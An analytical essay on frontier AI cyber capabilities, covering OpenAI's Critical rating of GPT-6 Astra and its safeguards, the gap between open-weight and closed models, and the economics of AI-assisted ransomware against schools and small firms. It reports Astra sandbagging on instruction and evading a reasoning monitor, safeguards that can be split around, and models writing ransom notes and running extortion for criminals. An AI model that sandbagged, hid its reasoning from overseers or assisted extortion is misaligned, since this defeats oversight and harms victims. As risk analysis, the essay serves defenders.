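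OpenAI's competitors have similar arrangements. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, Anthropic reserves the full cyber ability of its Mythos models for a restricted programme, and Google offers a more permissive cyber model only to vetted defenders. The three companies word their thresholds differently but have reached much the same policy, which suggests that the exact wording matters less than the decision about who gets access.

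OpenAI acknowledges gaps in the safeguards. A user can split an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts or products. This is a particular problem for attacks on poorly defended networks, where many of the steps, such as listing user accounts or copying files, are also routine for administrators. A separate system monitors whether Astra exceeds its instructions, but it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. With some kinds of software access, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the agent's work.

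### What the rating did not prevent

OpenAI soon offered cheaper models with weaker protection. On 22 September it published its safety findings for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High and gave the safeguards designed for the GPT-5.6 generation. GPT-6 Sol did not refuse 20.2% of the difficult cyber prompts, more than twice the share for Astra. Weaker safeguards on these models make sense if the danger is attacks on hardened targets, but someone who wants to steal from a charity with no security staff may do better with a cheaper model that refuses less.

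*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that security concerns would probably delay GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and OpenAI also rated it Critical. It was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, but the framework has no level above Critical, so a council could not tell from the second rating how quickly the danger was growing.

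The rating also could not affect attackers who use other companies' models. The attackers in Anthropic's autumn cases had broken into real organisations using models less capable than Anthropic's best.

### Can a developer judge itself?

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, decided that Astra had crossed it, and then decided that its own safeguards were good enough to sell the model. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. OpenAI had an obvious commercial incentive to find its safeguards sufficient. The full report on them is private, partly because it could help attackers.

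In OpenAI's defence, it gave its own product the most serious rating available and published unflattering results. Outside evaluators also supported the rating. Irregular found a sharp increase in the model's ability, and AISI later judged the Zero Energy results consistent with Critical. But both assessed what the model could do, while the release depended on a separate judgement that the safeguards would hold. The main outside evidence for that judgement comes from four red-teaming companies that the system card does not name.

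Legislation has changed this only a little, because the developer still chooses the threshold. Jackson and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, requires developers to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk, which then trigger duties to reduce the risk and disclose it.

A threshold based on test scores works only if the model tries its best, whether OpenAI or an outside tester runs the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases in one test and none in another. In the first test, the monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, though there is no sign that Astra did this without being told to. The problem is unlikely to undermine the Critical rating, because hidden ability would only strengthen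 the case for it. The risk is greater with a future model that appears to fall just short of a threshold.

### Too late for the weakly defended

For small organisations, the most serious objection is that the Critical threshold covers the wrong targets. A model that can defeat a hardened browser could break into an office running old software long before. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network before OpenAI rated any model Critical.

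Three scenarios guided OpenAI's safeguards: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used systems, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with losses in the billions. A primary school losing its pupil records would be a far smaller harm than any of these. Jackson and colleagues object to the industry's focus on such scenarios, because rules about rare and novel attacks can overlook common ones that AI makes cheaper.

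There is a fair argument for limiting the Critical level to catastrophes, since the lower High level exists for everything else. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and given it refusal training and monitoring. But even the High threshold covers only attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automation of the search for useful flaws. An attacker who buys a stolen password may not face a hardened target or need to find a flaw. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, includes unsecured targets in its threshold, but only where an attack could cause critical damage.

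*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach, in which developers first test for the least sophisticated abilities that could cause harm. In its example, they test whether a model can raise a technically minded beginner to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. If it cannot, the developer can argue that more advanced dangers are unlikely too. A threshold this low gives much earlier warning than a higher one.

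A threshold for weakly defended targets also stops being useful sooner. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer can no longer say the model is safe because it is incapable, and has to show that the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI had reached that position by September 2026. Such a threshold would have given schools and councils several months' notice, which might have helped them argue for a security budget, but it would not have kept the models away from criminals.

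### Replacing the cut-off with an estimate

Jackson and colleagues criticize vague words such as "significant" and complain that it is often unclear what a developer is comparing its model with. If each new model is compared only with the last one, the danger can grow without any model meeting the threshold. For example, a developer might count a 50% improvement as significant. If each of its next five models were 30% more useful to attackers than the one before, none would meet that threshold, but the fifth would be 3.7 times as useful to attackers as the current model.

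They also dislike thresholds that a model has either crossed or not. In OpenAI's August statement, for example, "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5% or 95%.

Their alternative is to estimate the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point, or node, stands for something uncertain and has a probability attached. Arrows show which nodes affect which others. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

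The smallest useful version has two linked nodes. Take phishing, which is the paper's own example. The first node is whether an attacker's email is an ordinary mass mailing or a message that AI has tailored to its reader. The second is whether the reader clicks. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of AI-tailored messages and 12% of ordinary ones. If one malicious message in five is tailored (an invented figure), the overall chance of a click is:

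0.20 × 0.54 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.204, or about 20%.

If the tailored share rises to four in five, the chance of a click rises to about 46%. In the first case, learning that somebody clicked raises the probability that the message was tailored from 20% to 53% (0.108 ÷ 0.204).

Suppose a government considers a 40% chance of a click intolerable. In the network, the chance reaches 40% when two-thirds of malicious messages are tailored, so officials can track that share and act before it gets that high. A yes-or-no threshold would not give them this warning.

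A third node represents the defender. Suppose an organisation's email filter stops 90% of malicious messages, whether or not they are tailored. If four in five messages are tailored, the chance that a given message arrives and gets a click is under 5%, compared with 46% in an organisation with no filter. The risk differs tenfold even though the attacker uses the same model, and a rating of the model alone cannot reflect that difference.

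Jackson and colleagues built only toy examples. Real networks would need many more nodes, and there is little evidence to fill them. They found no standard way to turn a model's test scores into probabilities. They also warn that experts disagree, that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that a network soon goes out of date if nobody maintains it. They accept that no calculation can determine how much risk is too much.

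Goemans and colleagues had given the main argument against such numbers more than a year earlier. They chose a threshold in words because nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one, and they thought figures would suggest a rigour that did not exist. This is a good reason not to let a network decide whether a company may release a model, at least for now, but a weaker reason not to build one. The one-in-five figure above is a guess, and the 20% result is only as reliable as that guess, but anyone who thinks the true share is three in five can redo the calculation and get 37%. There is no comparable way to check a company's claim that an increase in risk was not "significant".

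## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the spread of attack capability to open-weight models

Most of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra depend on the model running on OpenAI's own computers, so they would stop working if the company published the weights. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found it about as good at attacking simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model (one whose weights stay private) released in June.

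Anthropic could stop GTG-1002's campaign because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have stepped in, and outsiders would know far less about the campaign.

### Two ways to measure the gap

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI matched each leading open-weight model with an earlier closed model that was about as good at hacking, then counted the months between their releases. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

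The shorter gap comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest are suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a model five months older.

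The longer gap appears on cyber ranges, which require a model to carry out a whole attack. On The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at release.

Compounding errors may explain part of the difference between the two methods. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether that step was too hard for it or whether it had lost track of a long plan. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, so one difficult step can add months to the measured gap.

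The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore save money with V4-Pro even if it failed often. If it succeeded only once in 20 attempts at a task that Opus 4.5 always completed, each success would cost $5.60, less than half the cost with Opus 4.5.

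### Kimi K3 in July

The July estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in April. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, providing an early test. AISI examined the model with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shortly before the weights were due to be released.

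*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that OpenAI later used to test Astra, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome in the test, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

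But K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests that it was about five months behind. Measured from the first completed attack by any model, the gap was only about three months, although Mythos Preview had completed the attack more often than K3.

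The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason why K3 was weaker at exploits than at general tasks. Developers can use a technique called distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, they would have included few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. This account of K3's training is a hypothesis. If it is correct, safeguards on closed models might slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models, but only for developers who depend on distillation for those skills.

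### What Kimi K3.1 Pro could and could not do

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot also tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing cyber-related material from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still scored higher than K3.

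In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
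| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, such as running antivirus software on every machine and turning off weaker login methods. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no logins, and the only way in is a vulnerable website that the designers left exposed on purpose. The machines are patched and the accounts have limited permissions. Mythos 5 reached step 21. K3.1 Pro, an openly available model, once got from the website to the end of the attack without human help, although AISI had made sure that a route existed. This single success is significant because The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and the Astra tests on Zero Energy all skipped the break-in.

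Neither model could complete Zero Energy, which has no planted route, and AISI concluded that neither could compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they finished, so the 12 failures show a large difference from Astra. They don't rule out an occasional success, since a model that succeeded a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 12.

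"Comparable" also allows for a real difference between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. A model that completed Doing Life 40% of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding at most twice in ten attempts, so Mythos 5 could be noticeably better than its score suggests. AISI did not test K3.1 Pro's ability to develop exploits, which Moonshot tried to reduce. Removing material on exploit development may have made the model less useful against hardened targets, but it did not stop the model from moving through an ordinary office network, where much of the work resembles the general computing tasks that Moonshot trained it to do better.

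K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. AISI tested the model as Moonshot supplied it to customers, but tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards switched off. The two models were therefore similar in ability but differed in what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

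Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and about $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The true figures could be higher, because a failing agent may run until it uses up its token budget. An attacker who can extort a few thousand pounds from a small firm could still afford either amount.

As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders and no cloud services. Even so, the defences on Doing Life may be better than those of a small office.

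### Why estimates of the gap differ

Mythos 5 came out in June, and the hosted version of K3.1 Pro followed in October, about four and a half months later. The gap is nearly five months if measured to early November, when K3.1 Pro's weights were due. Both figures fit AISI's July estimate, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. The October date matters more than it usually would because the hosted version refused nothing in AISI's tests.

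In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap, 6 to 7 months, using an index that combines scores from several cyber tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch counted from those releases to October. But GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August, so AISI's method of counting from one release to the next would give only about 4 to 5 months.

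Both ways of counting are valid. AISI's method measures how long a new closed model's abilities take to reach the public. Epoch's measures how old the publicly available abilities are on a particular day, an age that grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro appeared eight days after Epoch's estimate. Epoch also cautions that some of its scores rest on only a few tests.

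The length of the gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, the gap between its announcement and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was about seven months.

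Lyptus Research, which measures cyber time horizons, found a similar gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. General ability seems to spread faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models on 3 December.

The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same, if models improve faster. If the cyber time horizon of closed models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a five-month lead means they can complete tasks about 2.1 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(5/4.7)). If it doubles every 2.9 months, the same lead means tasks about 3.3 times as long. Defenders with the best closed models would have a larger advantage during those five months, but each new open-weight model would then give attackers a bigger increase in ability.

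### What the gap gives defenders

When a closed model first completes some kind of attack, defenders can expect that several months later attackers will have a model of similar ability without effective safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight model that can do what Astra did on Zero Energy between early January and early April 2027. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models at some point in 2027. A school that signed a one-year IT contract in September 2026 might therefore face attackers with such a model before the contract is up for renewal.

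This forecast is based on a handful of past releases and could be wrong for several reasons. It assumes that a developer will build a model that good and choose to publish it. Moonshot stated that it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but that aim still allows it to release models slightly behind the frontier. Governments might also intervene. In October China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding flaws, though these were still a draft. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it.

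Defenders could also get less notice than the estimates suggest. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not tune its methods to get the best out of them. Thieves could steal a closed model's weights and have its capabilities immediately. Attackers can already cause harm with closed models, as the criminals and activists in Anthropic's autumn cases did despite the safeguards.

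The gap also limits how much OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes can achieve. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and UK, as an admission that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning users. That goes a little too far, because restricted access still gives defenders several months, which can be enough to fix important software. However, an organisation gains nothing if it spends those months waiting.

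### The case for and against open release

AISI, which has no model to sell, lists several benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can run one privately, so its data never reaches the developer. It can also adapt the model to its own work, and nobody else can later change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights.

These benefits apply to cyber defence in particular. A clinic or its IT supplier could run a model privately to examine systems that hold patient records, without sending any data to a company abroad. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Small and public-interest systems are often old and neglected, and their owners may not qualify for a closed developer's programme for vetted users. A model that refuses nothing also helps them,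 because testing a defence often requires the same steps as an attack. However, many of these organisations have nobody to run the model or act on its findings, while attackers who download it intend to use it.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and little had visibly changed in the month or so after its release. A wave of serious software flaws in late October made him nervous, but he largely kept his position. He expects a costly, turbulent period in which companies change how they maintain software. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

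Lambert's argument is persuasive against the most extreme predictions, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", but it is less reassuring for small organisations. K3.1 Pro did much more than write an exploit when it completed Doing Life Advanced. More thefts from schools and charities wouldn't look like a collapse of public infrastructure, and the victims could rarely tell whether an open-weight model was involved, so a month of little visible change is weak evidence that few such attacks occurred.

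The main argument against release is that it cannot be undone. If Moonshot discovers that criminals are using K3.1 Pro against hospitals, it can improve the next model but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Wrongly withholding a model also does harm, but the developer can reverse that decision the following week. This difference favours caution when nobody knows how much harm a model will do, though it does not show that the harm will exceed the benefits.

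As a compromise, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's cyber scores but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with such strong cyber skills, though OpenAI competes with them. Two weeks could help a large software company that is ready to act, but an organisation that installs updates once a month could miss the whole period.

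### Weights, computing power and a scaffold

To use a model's weights in an attack, a criminal also needs a machine with enough memory to run them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 44 times as much as a 32-gigabyte laptop has. Few ordinary criminals own a machine with that much memory. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes on the same assumption, which a single well-equipped server could provide.

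Attackers can instead pay someone else to run the model. AISI's $42 runs used Moonshot's model as a paid service, and other companies can host published weights. A hosting company can ban a customer, which restores a little control, but it may not monitor for attacks, and a banned customer can move to a competitor. The need for large machines may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the general performance of the best models within a year. If the same lag held for hacking, models with Mythos 5's hacking ability could run on home computers around mid-2027.

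An attacker also needs a scaffold, and a good one can matter as much as the choice of model. Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found in tests that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus at finding flaws in harder software, but that a good scaffold closed most of the difference. Building a scaffold from scratch takes skill, as it did for GTG-1002. Freely available attack agents now spare many attackers that work, so this requirement mainly holds back people who cannot set up and direct software that someone else has written.

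## Extortion and ransomware against hospitals, schools and small firms

An attacker with a capable model and a working scaffold still has to choose a victim and turn the break-in into money. Most criminals lock the victim's files with ransomware, steal them and threaten to publish them, or both. Either method can work on a hospital or a school because it holds private records and cannot stay closed for long.

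In three criminal campaigns since the summer of 2025, attackers used AI for different parts of this work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months before the company disclosed GTG-1002, describes a thief who used Claude Code to steal data and hold it to ransom. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an attacker with modest skills who got into hundreds of firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) gives a detailed account of the third campaign, a ransomware attack on a group of British schools, which the security company Bitdefender investigated.

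| | Data extortion, summer 2025 | Firewall campaign, 11 January to 18 February 2026 | 3AM ransomware, 10 to 19 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | At least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | A group of UK schools |
| Stages with signs of AI use | All, from reconnaissance to the ransom note | All, but mainly as planner and tool-writer | Work inside the network, including lateral movement |
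| Human role | Directed the operation and supplied preferred methods | Ran the tools and tried to follow the AI's plans | Apparently chose each objective |
| Outcome | Stolen data and six-figure ransom demands | Stolen logins from several organisations, but no reported ransomware | 37 encrypted machines and 40 stolen financial files |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's records of how the thief used Claude | The attacker's own files | Traces on the schools' machines |

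### From adviser to operator

The earliest campaign gave the model the most freedom, so the campaigns do not show a steady move towards autonomy. In it, Claude searched thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, helped during live break-ins and decided which data to take. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. For each victim, it planned several ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people whose records the thief had stolen.

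Jacob Klein of Anthropic said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic later wrote, in its November report on GTG-1002, that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. Both descriptions can be true if Klein meant that Claude worked at every stage, but someone who read only his would probably assume that nobody was directing the attack.

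The number of victims is also uncertain. The full report describes an operation "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations within a month, while Anthropic's shorter announcement describes 17 that the thief targeted. Neither establishes that all 17 lost data. The report gives the range of demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one place but mentions some above $500,000 in another. It does not state whether anyone paid, so it can't be used to determine how much the AI-assisted thief earned.

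The firewall attacker used at least two commercial AI services, mostly to write tools and plan attacks. AWS judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium and thought the attacker was one person or a small group seeking money. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a victim's network differed from the plan and could not work out why an attempt had failed.

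Even so, the campaign reached about 15 firewalls a day for 39 days. The number of organisations was lower, because some owned several of the devices. The attacker got much further into a smaller number of networks, taking complete sets of staff logins from several organisations and targeting their backups. Criminals often target backups before using ransomware, because a victim that can restore its files has less reason to pay. AWS therefore thought the attacker might have been preparing to use ransomware.

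The evidence for AI use is unusually good in this case because the attacker left plans, tools and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. AWS could read notes about failed attempts as well as successful ones. AI companies see what users ask their models to do, and victims see what happens on their own machines, but neither usually sees an attacker's own account of what went wrong.

The evidence is weakest for the schools, because Bitdefender had to infer that AI was used from traces in the network. Its main clue was that the attacker retried failed commands within 40 to 101 seconds, whether changing one detail or rewriting the whole command, but took minutes to start a new task. Bitdefender concluded that a person was probably choosing each task while a model handled the retries. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, adds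 that one command did not match the manual for the schools' backup software, a mistake typical of a model writing from memory.

This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that an agent ran them. A person who pasted each error message into a chatbot and copied back the answer might have worked at much the same pace. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) refers more cautiously to signs of "possible AI use".

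AI did not make this attack especially fast either. The intruder took passwords for the backup system on 10 September but did not encrypt anything until 19 September. That day, the intruder linked three separate networks within about three hours and reached 50 machines. Bitdefender could not establish how the intruder first got in, but thought the group already had all the skill and money the attack needed. If so, AI mainly saved the group labour. Bitdefender expects more such attacks in 2027 because the division of work makes economic sense for criminals.

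More autonomous ransomware existed by then. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) describes a July report by the security company NCC Group on Jadepuffer, which can steal logins, move through a network, take data and encrypt systems without a person controlling every step. It can also change its approach when something fails, which the firewall attacker had struggled to do.

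### Why attackers used to pass over small targets

The Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio developed the main economic explanation for why most badly protected people and organisations escape attack. They started from the observation that only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, though many neglected even basic security.

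*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from non-scalable ones. The cost of a scalable attack hardly rises with the number of people attacked. Sending a fraudulent email to two million addresses, for example, costs little more than sending it to one million. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs about twice as much. An attacker who works this way reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by finding victims who are worth more than average.

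*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives an example of a trick that can work against one person but lose money when tried on everybody. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* puts the argument as a condition. For an attack to be worth repeating, the average gain per attempt must be greater than the average cost:

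E[G] > C

The average gain, E[G], covers all attempts, including those that earn nothing. The cost, C, includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. If an attempt has a probability *p* of ending in a payment of *R*, the condition becomes *p* × *R* > *C*. An attack on a charity that could pay very little may not meet this condition, even if the charity's network is easy to break into.

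The attacker also can't tell in advance who will pay. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. To do that, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest (10,000 ÷ 20). Such signs are rare, so the attacker leaves most profitable targets alone too.

Cheaper attempts weaken this protection too. If the cost of an attempt fell to a twentieth while payments stayed the same, the attacker would need only one success in 400, and a sign 25 times as common among profitable targets as among others would be enough to choose targets by. If at least one organisation in 400 would pay, the attacker could attack every organisation on a list.

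Herley's argument was mainly about individuals, whose stolen passwords are hard to turn into money because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and most other accounts are worth almost nothing. He mentioned ransomware only briefly, as something that works best on people without good backups. This part of the argument is now dated, because ransomware has removed much of the difficulty for criminals who attack organisations. They can demand payment from a school for its own files instead of finding another buyer.

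Small size never fully protected a firm, because criminals attacked whatever victims their scans found. They could scan many targets at once, but the work after entry took hours of human labor. A small firm was therefore more likely to be spared a prolonged intrusion than to go unnoticed. AI agents could make the work after entry scalable too.

### When an attempt costs almost nothing

To illustrate the defender's view with invented figures, suppose each attempt on one of these organisations has a 2% chance of ending in a payment.

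| Invented organisation | What it could pay | Average gain to the attacker per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Secondary school | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Dental practice | $10,000 | $200 |
| Village charity | $1,000 | $20 |

An organisation's small size stops protecting it when an attempt costs less than the figure in the last column, even if the organisation is no richer or more careless than before. If an attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labour, only the hospital is worth attacking. At $500 the school is worth attacking too, at $100 so is the dental practice, and at $10 so is the charity.

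Weak defences can make a poorer target as attractive to criminals as a richer one. If the hospital's security team cuts the chance of a payment to 0.2%, the average gain from attacking the hospital drops to $1,000, the same as for the school. A criminal with no special interest in hospitals would then have no reason to prefer it to the school.

One real campaign suggests that attacks using AI can now cost very little. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from 25 September 2026 and breached about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on the models, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. Both figures are below the $168 cost of AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra, though breaching a website may achieve much less than taking control of a whole network.

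The $50 also leaves out the hacker's time, the cost of preparing the agents and whatever it takes to make money from a breach. For the campaign to match the 2% chance in the invented example, about a quarter of the breached companies would have had to pay a ransom. Cheap attacks let hackers target both large and small organisations, and the victims of this campaign included the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

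Collecting a ransom may now be harder than breaking in. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an American company that agreed to pay a ransomware gang in the autumn. Guy Segal, chief executive of the security firm Sygnia, said the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and would come back when it had capacity. This is one executive's account of a single case, but it fits the bottleneck argument if the gang had automated its break-ins and still negotiated by hand.

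That human work might keep protecting the smallest organisations. In the invented example, if each negotiation takes $500 of a criminal's time, the charity's $1,000 payment leaves only $500, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it costs less than $10. An organisation that could pay no more than $500 would never be worth attacking. But criminals are automating this stage too, and in 2025 they were already using Claude to set ransom amounts and write the notes.

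Schools also seem to rarely pay ransoms. Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup* counted 251 attacks on education providers in 2025, with an average demand of $464,000 across the 24 cases where the amount was known. None of the victims confirmed paying, and 12 said they had not. Some probably did pay, since schools have good reason not to disclose it.

A low rate of payment might eventually make criminals lose interest in schools, but only if attempts stayed expensive. The payment rate is also a poor guide to the harm each attack does, because a school that refuses to pay suffers much of the same damage as one that pays. Comparitech's *Ransomware gang claims attack and data theft from UK city school* (2026) reports that St Anne's Catholic School in Southampton closed for four days after a ransomware attack that March. Nobody has reported any use of AI in the attack.

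Activists and spies do not need to make a profit, so having little money would not have protected a small political organisation from the lone activist in Anthropic's autumn cases.

### Few staff, old systems and borrowed expertise

Schools are the clearest example of how few resources many small organisations have to defend themselves. A specialist quoted in Education Week (2025) described American school districts as caught between highly sophisticated attackers and "very limited budgets and very limited staffing". *Ransomware Detection for Securing Hybrid Learning Environments in Educational Institutions* (Kampouris and Jenkins, 2026) points to limited security spending and sometimes outdated infrastructure. It also notes that schools' valuable data makes them attractive targets despite their small budgets.

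The same shortage leaves fewer people to deal with an attack. A case study from England's Department for Education describes an attack on the Active Learning Trust, a group of schools, in the summer of 2024. The response took more than 1,200 hours of specialist work, equivalent to over seven months for one full-time person, and the incident cost more than £500,000 in total. Staff worked around the clock to open the trust's special schools and again to prepare for A-level results. Because the attack came close to the summer holidays, it disrupted pupils much less than it would have in the middle of a term.

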